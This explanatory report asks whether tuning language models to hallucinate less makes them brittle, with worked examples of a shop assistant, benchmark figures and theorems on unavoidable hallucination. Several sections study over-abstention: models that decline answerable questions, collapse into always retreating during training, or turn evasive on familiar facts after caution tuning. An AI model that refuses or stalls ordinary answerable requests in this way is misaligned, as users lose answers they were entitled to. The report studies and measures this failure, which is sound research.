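# Does Reducing Hallucination Make Language Models More Brittle?

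## What the question means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state false things as confidently as true ones. Researchers call this hallucination. Developers can reduce it in several ways, some of which work at least partly by making the model more reluctant to answer. The worry is that a model trained to be cautious on one set of questions may behave badly on another.

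A hypothetical shop sells kettles and toasters and runs a support assistant built on a language model. In a test of 1,000 customer questions, the assistant answers every one and gets 200 wrong. The developers then tune it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, and on the same test it answers 700 and gets 35 wrong. Later, the shop starts selling air conditioners. The tuned assistant might decline nearly every question about them, including ones answered on page one of the manual. Or it might still answer 700 in every 1,000 but get 210 of those wrong, while sounding as sure as before.

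### Counting answers and errors

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A statement can have one of these faults without the other. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. When someone asks who holds the office today, a model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world, while a model that gives the newer name may be right, but without support from the passage.

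Abstention means that a model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer reliably. In a safety refusal, by contrast, the model could answer but declines because answering would be harmful. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats both as abstention. That makes sense for a broad survey, but it blurs a measure of how well a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge. For example, an assistant that won't explain how to disable a kettle's safety cut-out probably has the information.

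Over-abstention, which many papers call over-refusal, means declining questions the model would have answered correctly. The usual measure, which Wen and colleagues list, is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. This slightly overstates the loss, because the model would have got some of those questions wrong.

Three quantities describe a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, C = P(answer). Selective risk is the error rate among the questions it answers, P(error given answer), and it has no value for a system that answers nothing. Multiply the two and the result is the number of errors per submitted question. For the invented assistant they look like this:

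| Situation | Answered, of 1,000 | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors per submitted question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| After tuning | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Before tuning, 300 answers withheld at random | 700 | 140 | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| Air conditioners, nearly silent | 40 | 2 | 4% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Air conditioners, still confident | 700 | 210 | 70% | 30% | 21% |

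As the third row illustrates, withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decision. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point about published rates in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They propose comparing systems at matched coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions.

The last column can also make a system look better than it is in another way. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on mathematics with a reward for falling back to "I don't know". On problems from the AIME, a hard school competition, errors fell from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. That is a large gain for a small loss. But errors per submitted question fell mostly because the model answered far fewer questions,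 and at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. At most 20.9% of problems were answered correctly before the training, so at most 17.8% were answered correctly afterwards, compared with the 8.9% answered wrongly.

### Ways to get fewer hallucinations

The most direct way to reduce hallucination is to encode more facts in the model. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that this accounts for most of the gains on simple factual questions, and that models have improved much less at distinguishing the facts they have encoded from those they haven't. A system can also retrieve evidence, such as search results or a manual, and answer from that. It can answer fewer questions, hedge its answers with words like "probably", or check a finished draft and correct or delete the claims that fail.

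These methods have different drawbacks. Neither knowing more nor hedging reduces coverage. Since a hallucination is something the model presents as fact, a wrong answer with an honest hedge no longer counts as one. Yona and colleagues favour hedging, but warn that if a model hedges everything, its hedges don't help the user judge any particular answer. Editing can change an answer's purpose without anyone noticing. Huang reports a comparison of two editing systems using the same retrieved evidence. One raised the share of supported text by 12.9 points but preserved the full intent of the draft in only 16% of cases. The other raised it by 8.0 points and preserved the full intent in 90%.

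Huang classifies methods differently, by where they act: the evidence in the prompt, the scores that pick each next word, the model's internal states, the claims in a finished draft, or the decision whether to answer. A change to word scores might make a model use a passage better or abstain more, so a technique's name isn't enough to tell how it affected coverage.

### Conservative, less confident, better calibrated

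People who call a tuned model "more cautious" can mean at least three different changes. Telling them apart requires a confidence estimator, which is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be correct. To get this score, a developer might ask the model how sure it is, measure how often several sampled answers agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activity.

Suppose the estimator scores ten answers. Five get 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five get 0.7, and two of those are right. The system shows any answer that scores 0.6 or more, so it shows all ten, and four are wrong.

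Any one of three changes would make the system show the same five answers, one of them wrong. The first makes the system more conservative by raising the threshold to 0.8. The second keeps the original threshold but makes the model less confident by subtracting 0.2 from every score, so the scores become 0.7 and 0.5. The third also keeps the original threshold but makes the model better calibrated, which means adjusting its stated confidence to match the actual rate of correct answers, so the 0.9s become 0.8 and the 0.7s become 0.4.

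All three changes reduce coverage from 100% to 50% and selective risk from 40% to 20%, so they look identical from outside, but the resulting systems are different. After the uniform cut, a threshold of 0.4 restores all ten answers and removes the apparent caution. Only the calibrated scores match how often the answers are correct. Calibration would have increased coverage if the original scores had been too low.

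None of the three changes improved discrimination, which is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher score. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1.0 for perfect separation. In the example it is about 0.71 (counting ties as half a win) before and after every change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. An estimator can also fail in the opposite way. If it gives 0.6 to every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but, as Yona and colleagues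 point out, has no discrimination.

The better a model discriminates between its right and wrong answers, the fewer right answers it loses by abstaining. If its answers did not change, the shop's tuned assistant gave up 135 right answers out of 800 to remove 165 wrong ones, which is a small loss for that many errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its valid answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in the literature for realistic factual questions, the loss was still about 28%. It became negligible only at about 0.95.

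### Four forms of brittleness

The term "brittleness" comes from engineering. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes it as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries, and calls the range inside those boundaries an envelope. A language model's operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which it has been shown to meet its error and coverage targets. In this report, brittleness means a large loss of accuracy, coverage or error control after a modest change in inputs or settings. What counts as a modest change is a judgment call. Typos surely count, and inputs about a new range of household appliances probably do.

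A model's accuracy can fall when only the surface of a question changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered standard test questions with typos, stray spaces, added phrases and rewordings that left the right answer the same, and average performance dropped by as much as about 21%. Two commercial models from 2025 did better than that. On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which the team ran with minimal reasoning. The study did not involve any hallucination fix, so its results show how brittle a model can be before anyone tunes it for caution.

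The system can also miss its error target, because a confidence threshold that controlled errors on the old questions may not do so on the new ones. The shop set a target of 5% and gets 30% on air conditioners. Missing the target differs somewhat from a fall in accuracy. A model that would get fewer questions right on the new topic can still meet the target by abstaining more, and one that would get nearly as many right can miss it because its confidence scores rose.

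The assistant could also stop giving most of its useful answers. If it answers only 40 of 1,000 questions, it still meets the target, and errors fall to 0.2% of submitted questions. A dashboard that tracked only hallucinations would show this as an improvement.

In the last form of brittleness, a small change to a setting flips a model's behaviour even when the inputs stay the same. Arora and colleagues trained a small network to cross a maze, with a full reward for reaching the goal, a partial reward for retreating to a safe square and nothing for hitting a wall. In one standard training method, a partial reward of 0.1 drove retreating towards zero. At 0.2, the network still had some success but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 up, it collapsed into always retreating, although all the mazes were solvable. Their own method avoids this collapse, so the hazard comes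 from a particular way of training and isn't inevitable when a network is taught caution. The partial reward is also set during training, when developers at least have a chance to notice the problem.

Reducing hallucination can also damage a model's other abilities, but this is a side effect rather than brittleness, because it appears on familiar inputs. Yona and colleagues warn that tuning a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive on well-known facts, or less helpful with reasoning, code and creative work. For some products, this may well be the largest drawback.

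### What can change about the inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used to train or tune a system and the inputs it receives in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard three kinds: covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. These categories were designed for classifiers and only roughly fit a question-answering system, so it helps to consider specific cases.

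The air conditioners are an example of a new topic. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates it with a classifier that learned from photographs of dogs and is then given drawings of dogs.

A change in the mix of cases is harder to spot, because the cases themselves are familiar. Suppose the assistant errs on 2% of routine questions and 20% of questions about faults. If one question in ten is about faults, selective risk is 3.8%. If a product recall raises that to six in ten, selective risk rises to 12.8%, even though the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before. The nearest textbook term is label shift, where the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same.

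A new kind of unanswerable question tests whether the model learned to notice when it lacks knowledge or only learned to recognize the kinds of unanswerable questions it had seen before. For example, an assistant may have learned to decline questions about discontinued machines, but a customer might ask how to empty the water tank of a machine that doesn't have one.

New answer options matter when the system chooses from a list. If the assistant routes complaints to one of four departments and the shop opens a fifth, some old answers become wrong, and every old confidence score came from a choice among four. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also counts the arrival of a new class as label shift, which shows how loosely the term is used. Finally, concept shift changes the right answer to an old question, as when the shop cuts its returns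 period from 30 days to 14.

### Two readings of caution

On one view, caution narrows what a system can do, because the model learns to decline from a limited set of examples, links declining to some surface feature of them, and then declines when it shouldn't. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which training on "I don't know" examples led to more incorrect refusals. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to abstain on questions about time. It found that some of the skill carried over to other subjects, but concluded that abstention is hard to generalise.

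On the other view, models should be cautious on unfamiliar inputs. Under the definition in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a robust model returns either the right answer or "not known" on inputs from outside the familiar distribution. Some evidence supports this view too. Arora and colleagues trained their cautious model only on mathematics, yet on a benchmark of unanswerable questions from history, medicine and other fields, its abstention score (an F1, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.472 under a mildly cautious instruction to 0.677 under the most cautious one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports a small model that declined more of the unanswerable questions in a dataset it had never trained on, while its accuracy on answerable ones hardly changed.

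Woods would probably not call a bare "I don't know" graceful. In his account, a system copes at its boundary by bringing in new resources and responses. For the shop, that would mean passing the customer to a person who knows about air conditioners.

Which view fits a system depends on what the model would have said if it had answered. Suppose the untuned assistant would have got 450 of the 1,000 air-conditioner questions wrong. The nearly silent version then gives up 512 right answers and avoids 448 wrong ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the untuned assistant would have got only 150 wrong, the nearly silent version gives up 812 right answers to avoid 148 wrong ones, and it is better only if the harm is more than about 5.5 times the good. The shop can find out which case applies by running the untuned assistant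 on the same questions and grading every answer.

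## Checking whether the model answers better or only answers less

When a change reduces hallucination, evaluators should first measure how many errors the old system would make if it answered only as many questions as the new one. If the two make about the same number, a confidence threshold on the old system would have achieved as much as the change did. The test needs a fixed set of questions, the old system's graded answer to each, and a confidence score for each answer.

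A hallucination rate can't replace this test. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

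| Score | Answers 5%, 99% right | Answers 80%, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Right answers, as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Right minus wrong, in points | 4.9 | 64 |
| Right answers, as a share of answers given | 99% | 90% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 0.05% | 28.6% |

Most of these scores implicitly assign a value to "I don't know". The first row scores it the same as a right answer, the second the same as a wrong one, and the third halfway between. The fourth ignores abstentions, so a model can score well on it by answering almost no questions. Published work calls both the first row and the last "hallucination rate", so anyone comparing two such rates should check their denominators.

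### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the old model's error rate at any coverage. To plot it, a developer sorts the model's answers from most to least confident and works down the list, recording the share of questions answered so far (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (risk). For the ten answers scored 0.9 and 0.7 in the earlier example, risk is 20% at half coverage and 40% at full coverage.

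If the scores carried no information, the curve would be roughly flat at the model's overall error rate. If they ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the curve would stay at zero until the right answers ran out. Real curves lie between these two. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) splits the gap between a real curve and the ideal one into five sources of error, including poor ranking of the answers.

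Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all coverage levels. This is convenient for ranking methods, but two curves can cross, so the method with the smaller area can still have the higher risk at some coverage levels. A shop that has to answer 70% of its customers' questions should compare the methods at 70% coverage.

A model trained to abstain decides for itself when to answer, so it has only one coverage and one risk instead of a full risk-coverage curve. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare its risk with the other system's risk at the same coverage. Adding a threshold to the trained model doesn't produce the full curve, because a threshold can withhold more answers but can't restore those the model never gave.

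### Two ways to lower the error rate

At a fixed coverage, errors can fall only if the system gives better answers or gets better at choosing which ones to withhold. Zhang and colleagues express this as an equation that separates the two effects.

Suppose the old model answers all N questions, and the new system answers a share c of them. Some answers that used to be wrong are now right, and some that used to be right are now wrong. Other wrong answers disappear because the system abstains. So:

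errors after = errors before − (corrected − broken) − wrong answers withheld

The new system gives cN answers, and dividing everything by that number turns the error count into selective risk:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the old model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans, which the paper calls answering ability, is the net number of corrections as a share of the answers given. G_dis, or distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the old model got wrong. The factor (1 − c)/c is needed because G_dis is measured over the questions withheld and risk over the questions answered.

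If the old model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, r₀ is 0.4. Suppose a new system withholds 300 of those answers, 240 of which were wrong. Coverage is then 0.7 and G_dis is 240/300, or 0.8. If the remaining answers haven't changed, G_ans is zero and the risk is 0.571 − 0.343 ≈ 0.229. Counting directly gives the same result, since 160 of the remaining 700 answers are wrong, or 22.9%.

Now suppose the new system also corrects 35 more of its 700 remaining answers than it makes wrong. G_ans is then 35/700, or 0.05, and risk falls to 125/700, or 17.9%. The system could reach the same risk through better withholding alone if 275 of its 300 withheld answers were wrong, instead of 240, which would raise G_dis from 80% to about 92%.

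Two extremes help in reading a result like this. Withholding 300 answers at random would remove about 120 wrong ones and leave the risk at 40%. Withholding only wrong answers would leave 100 errors among 700, or 14.3%, the lowest risk that any ranking of the old model's answers could reach at that coverage. With 700 answers on each side, chance alone can move the difference between two such error rates by about four points in either direction, so a five-point gain is only just convincing.

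The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any system. But it counts an abstention as good whenever the old model got the question wrong, even if the new model learned the answer in training and still declined to give it.

### Training to abstain or training to answer

Zhang and colleagues used the equation to find out what training a model to abstain adds. They tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on three sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), which the models had to answer from memory. For each of the nine combinations of model and question set, they trained separate versions with three methods. R-Tuning uses examples labelled "sure" or "unsure", while TruthRL and UCPO use rewards.

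The first comparison was between TruthRL and the untrained starting model with a confidence threshold. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the starting model had got 84.3% wrong on average. For questions withheld by a threshold on the average probability of the answer's words, the figure was only 59.5%. But it was 84.6% with a threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much ten additional sampled answers differ in meaning. On average, then, TruthRL was no better at choosing what to withhold than a semantic entropy threshold applied to the starting model.

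TruthRL still had lower risk because it gave better answers. Its net corrections came to 5.1% of the answers it gave. With Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, at 72.7% coverage, TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for the starting model with semantic entropy. Better answers lowered risk by 6.1 points, and slightly worse withholding raised it by 0.2 points.

If the gain comes from better answers, a developer could train for those directly. The team did this with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, so declining scored no better than a wrong answer. They then used a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to identify and withhold its least confident answers. They call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select", or TAPS. Each row below compares systems at the coverage of the method on the left, with risk averaged over the nine combinations.

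| Method of teaching abstention | Its own risk | Starting model with probe | Accuracy-trained model with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (no reward for abstaining) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO fail the test at the start of this section, because on average a developer would have done better to put a threshold on the original model. TruthRL passes, and the accuracy-trained model is only slightly better. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward, the accuracy-trained model had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk averaged 1.5 points lower over all 27. That difference comes from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where it was about 5 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average.

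There is firmer evidence that accuracy training helped the threshold, since it lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same estimator on the starting model. The threshold also lets the developer change coverage later, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed coverage. But the developer has to maintain the estimator. A probe must be trained on graded answers and refitted after accuracy training, which can weaken the model's own confidence signals. Semantic entropy needs no labels but requires extra samples for every question.

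The design limits how far these results apply. The study trained and tested each model on the same kind of questions, so it can't show which approach copes better when inputs change. It also matched coverage by ranking the answers to the test questions, whereas a deployed system has to set its threshold in advance. Grading is a smaller concern, because the language model that did it agreed with human judgments on 91% of 300 sampled outputs, and nearly all its mistakes were correct answers marked as not correct.

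A model can give better answers without learning more facts. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, found that leading models already encode nearly all the tested facts but fail to recall many of them. This finding somewhat revises the previous section's account, in which most of the progress came from encoding more facts. A developer may be able to increase G_ans by improving recall.

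### What weak discrimination costs

Yona and colleagues measure the harm from weak discrimination with the simulation mentioned earlier, which cuts errors from 25% to 5%. They generated 25,000 artificial answers and drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, with higher scores on average for right answers than for wrong ones. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect, so that weak discrimination was the only remaining problem.

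The 5% is a share of all questions, not of the answers given. At an AUROC of 0.71, the system gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about one in eight of its answers is still wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| AUROC | Valid answers discarded | Right answers left, per 100 questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 12% |
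| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | 8% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | under 7% |

A developer who wants only 5% of the *given* answers to be wrong must withhold many more right answers. In the 0.71 case, the two distributions that Yona and colleagues published imply withholding about 97% of them. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the distributions at the very highest scores, so it is best treated as a warning to decide what the error rate is a percentage of before promising a target.

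All of these figures are simulated, but researchers have measured AUROC on real models, and Yona and colleagues collected published results. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Both models are old, and a newer one could well score higher or make fewer errors to begin with. Some researchers also think that models contain a usable representation of truth that better probes will find. Yona and colleagues note this objection but doubt that such a representation exists for rare facts.

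AUROC doesn't show how many right answers are lost in meeting a particular target error rate, so they recommend plotting right answers against wrong answers at every threshold. A new method should give more right answers than the old one at the same error rate. This is nearly the same test as matched coverage, except that it holds the error rate fixed instead of the coverage. It may suit a developer who has an error limit to meet and no particular coverage in mind.

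### Hedging instead of withholding

Yona and colleagues favour hedging because it keeps many correct answers that abstaining would lose. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are correct, abstaining on all 100 loses the 60 correct ones. Hedging keeps them and attaches a warning to all 100 answers.

For this to work, the hedges have to match the model's internal uncertainty. Yona and colleagues call this match faithful uncertainty, and they measure it by comparing the model's internal confidence with the confidence its wording conveys. Internal confidence is the share of repeated samples that don't contradict the answer, so if four samples in ten contradict it, confidence is 0.6. Conveyed confidence is how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, judging only by the wording, though another language model is used in place of the reader. If the wording suggests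 0.95 and internal confidence is 0.6, the gap is 0.35 and faithfulness is 0.65. For a response with several claims, the score is the average across claims.

Current models do poorly at matching their wording to their internal confidence. Leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of the score that weights every confidence level equally, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to internal confidence.

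Hedging does not help when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the shop's assistant gives the same wrong interval for descaling a kettle in all ten samples. Its internal confidence is 1.0, so the faithful wording is a flat statement. The answer gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it is a hallucination. Yona and colleagues accept this, calling such errors "honest mistakes" and leaving them to improvements in what models know.

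These mistakes are probably not rare. Semantic entropy also relies on agreement between samples, and its average AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the wrong one looks more certain. A model that hedged faithfully on that signal would sound surer of the wrong answer in those pairs. So hedging, like abstaining, is limited by how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. But hedging changes who makes the final decision. A customer who can check "probably every three months" against the manual is better off with the hedge than with no answer. A program that issues refunds automatically has to turn the hedge back into a yes or no, which brings back the threshold and its drawbacks.

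Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge without its hedges reflecting how uncertain it is, for example by hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. On the old questions, this might look just like faithful uncertainty. When the inputs change, as when the shop adds air conditioners, the assistant could hedge on every question about them or on none.

A developer who switches a model to hedging will also need a different way to grade the answers, because some tests give no credit for hedging a wrong one. The grading instructions in Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, count a wrong statement as incorrect even if it comes with "although I'm not sure, I think".

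### Where current models stand

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It scores abstentions separately from errors. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly. This version leaves out the easiest questions, so most models score lower on it than on the first. Fable 5.2's net score and accuracy imply that it gets about 12% of questions wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. The board's "hallucination rate" divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly (the last row of the first table),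 which would put Fable 5.2's rate at somewhat over half.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, which means it almost always declines when it doesn't have the right answer. But it isn't in the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so it answers at most about 66% of questions correctly. This is a milder, real example of the puzzle about the 5% and 80% models. Gemini 4 Carbon's percentage of correct answers is at least 13 points lower than Fable 5.2's, but it makes far fewer errors. Fable 5.2 might match it by giving only its most confident answers, but we can't tell from the published scores.

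LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. In its June review of Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models with downloadable weights, so LFM3-1.7B probably answers few of the questions correctly. A buyer who sorted the leaderboard by hallucination rate alone would find it above nearly every leading model.

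Two model upgrades scored on the earlier version of the test show why it helps to look at right and wrong answers separately. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 raised accuracy from Fable 5's 65.4% to 67.2%, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates imply that it got about 1.8 points more questions right and 1.8 points more wrong, and its net score stayed level. A model that only guessed more often, and guessed right half the time, would produce the same pattern. Early in 2026, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 55% accuracy, one point below Gemini 3 Pro. It scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro with slightly fewer right answers, so it must have made fewer errors.

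SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions from Google, scores models by the harmonic mean of their accuracy over all questions and their accuracy over the questions they attempt. The imagined 5% model would score about 9 and the 80% model 80. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported plain accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions and found that how often models decline to answer depends heavily on the prompt. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, when the questions were given without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch began adding a short instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test". Among the models it reran, the average share of questions declined fell from 15%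 to under 1%.

Because changing a few sentences of the prompt moves coverage that far, a comparison between two models has to use the same prompt for both, and a developer should measure coverage again whenever the prompt changes. The matched comparison also needs the old model to answer every question, and many commercial models decline some. The instruction to guess recovers most of the missing answers, although it might also change some of the answers these models would have given anyway.

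## What the proofs rule out

Each theorem cited as proof that zero hallucinations is impossible rules out a combination of properties, and most products need only some of those properties. The theorems are sound, but none of them prevents a system from meeting a target such as "answer 70% of questions and get at most 5% of those answers wrong".

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that some models have to produce falsehoods even if their training text contains none. The theorem is about models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It covers only arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts.

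Suppose the training text is ten notes, each giving someone's birthday. Three give Ann's, three give Ben's, two give Carla's, one gives Dev's and one gives Ewa's. Two of the ten notes, or 20%, give a birthday that appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next note gives the birthday of someone not yet mentioned is also roughly 20%. A model that imitates the text well will therefore give new people's birthdays about 20% of the time. The training text doesn't contain those birthdays, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of them will be false.

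Ten notes are far too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their version includes the corrections for sample size, and it holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data, w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, N is the number of training examples, and δ is the model's miscalibration. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million birthday examples and under 8% for one million.

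Calibration here has a different meaning from the earlier one. It compares the probability the model gives its likelier responses with how often those responses occur in the training text. A model that gives the birthdays it has seen and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors. But 20% of the text consists of birthdays the model would never give, so δ is 20 points and the minimum error rate falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system that answers using a database and a calculator and declines everything else.

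Such a system can still be calibrated in the ordinary sense, because it can be certain of every answer it gives and always be right. So the theorem doesn't show that abstention makes confidence scores less accurate. GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions did become less accurate after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala reprint a chart of this result, but they note that it shows a different quantity from the one in their proof.

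They also warn against reading the theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. It sets no minimum hallucination rate for arithmetic, which follows rules, or for facts that appear many times in the training data. Real book and article titles tend to appear in many places, so invented ones probably have some other cause.

### Only true statements, and all of them

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a model can avoid every false statement and still be able to produce every true one. They define a "language" as a set of valid strings, which we can think of as all the true statements. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It sees random examples from the true language and never sees a statement labelled false.

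A model is consistent if the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero as it sees more examples. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string it hasn't seen goes to one. The theorem is that no model that writes one word at a time, as today's language models do, can have both properties when no learner could eventually work out the true language from examples alone. This is the case for most interesting lists of candidate languages.

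A hypothetical manufacturer numbers its appliances from 1 upwards, and the range either stops at some number or goes on forever. There are infinitely many true statements about each appliance. A model has seen examples of these statements, and the highest appliance number in them so far is 40. If it makes statements about number 41, it hallucinates if the range stops at 40, but if it never goes past 40, it misses infinitely many true statements if the range continues. More examples may raise the highest number seen, but they never show whether the range stops there.

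The proof is by contradiction. If a model had both properties, its possible outputs would eventually match the unseen part of the true language exactly. Anyone could then find the true language by checking which strings the model can produce and discarding each candidate language that disagrees. This check is feasible for a model that writes one word at a time. But no method can find the true language for these lists, so no model can have both properties.

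A model that keeps its outputs valid by producing only a narrow range of them suffers from mode collapse. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes another case, a model that memorises its training examples. It contrasts this with a model that can output any string, which has complete breadth but no control over hallucination.

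The theorem still applies to models that abstain, because a model that declines to make a true statement has lost some breadth. It doesn't apply if the training data includes enough false examples labelled as false. A model can then have both properties for any countable list of candidates. In the catalogue, one such example about number 41 would show that the range stops before it. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to train models on human feedback after pretraining.

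A developer can also settle for less than complete breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, describe earlier work in which they ranked the true statements and found a generator that eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of any long enough stretch from the top of the ranking. Even a generator that knows the true language can't guarantee more than half in this setting, because it has to produce new statements, and an adversary who chooses the order of the examples can present the other half as examples before the generator produces them.

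The proofs, then, rule out a model that learns only from true examples, never errs and can state every truth. When a system loses valid answers because it can't reliably tell them from errors, that is a separate, practical problem.

### Gaining breadth through rare errors

Sometimes a generator can cover more by making a few errors. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the problem with deadlines. ("Time-sensitive" refers to these deadlines, not to facts going out of date.) The generator gets credit for a true statement only by producing it in time, and higher-ranked statements have earlier deadlines.

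For some lists of candidates, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee credit for any fixed share of the true statements, however late the deadlines are. In the catalogue, an adversary could show only examples about appliances 1 to 40 until the deadlines for many high-ranked statements about later appliances have passed. A generator that avoids errors has to stay within that range, so it misses those deadlines. When number 41 appears, the adversary can do the same thing again.

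Ganju and colleagues solve this by letting the generator guess occasionally. Most of the time, their algorithm follows a generator that eventually makes no errors. Now and then, it picks a candidate language at random from a growing list and outputs that language's next unused statement. The guesses never stop, but they become rare enough for the hallucination rate to approach zero. This restores the guarantee of one half if the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank, but not if they grow only in proportion.

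The minimum hallucination rate depends on the deadlines. If the statement at rank i is due by step i², the share of false outputs after t steps must stay somewhat above 1/√t, ignoring constants. That is about one in 1,000 after a million steps and one in 10,000 after 100 million. The total number of errors still rises, from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

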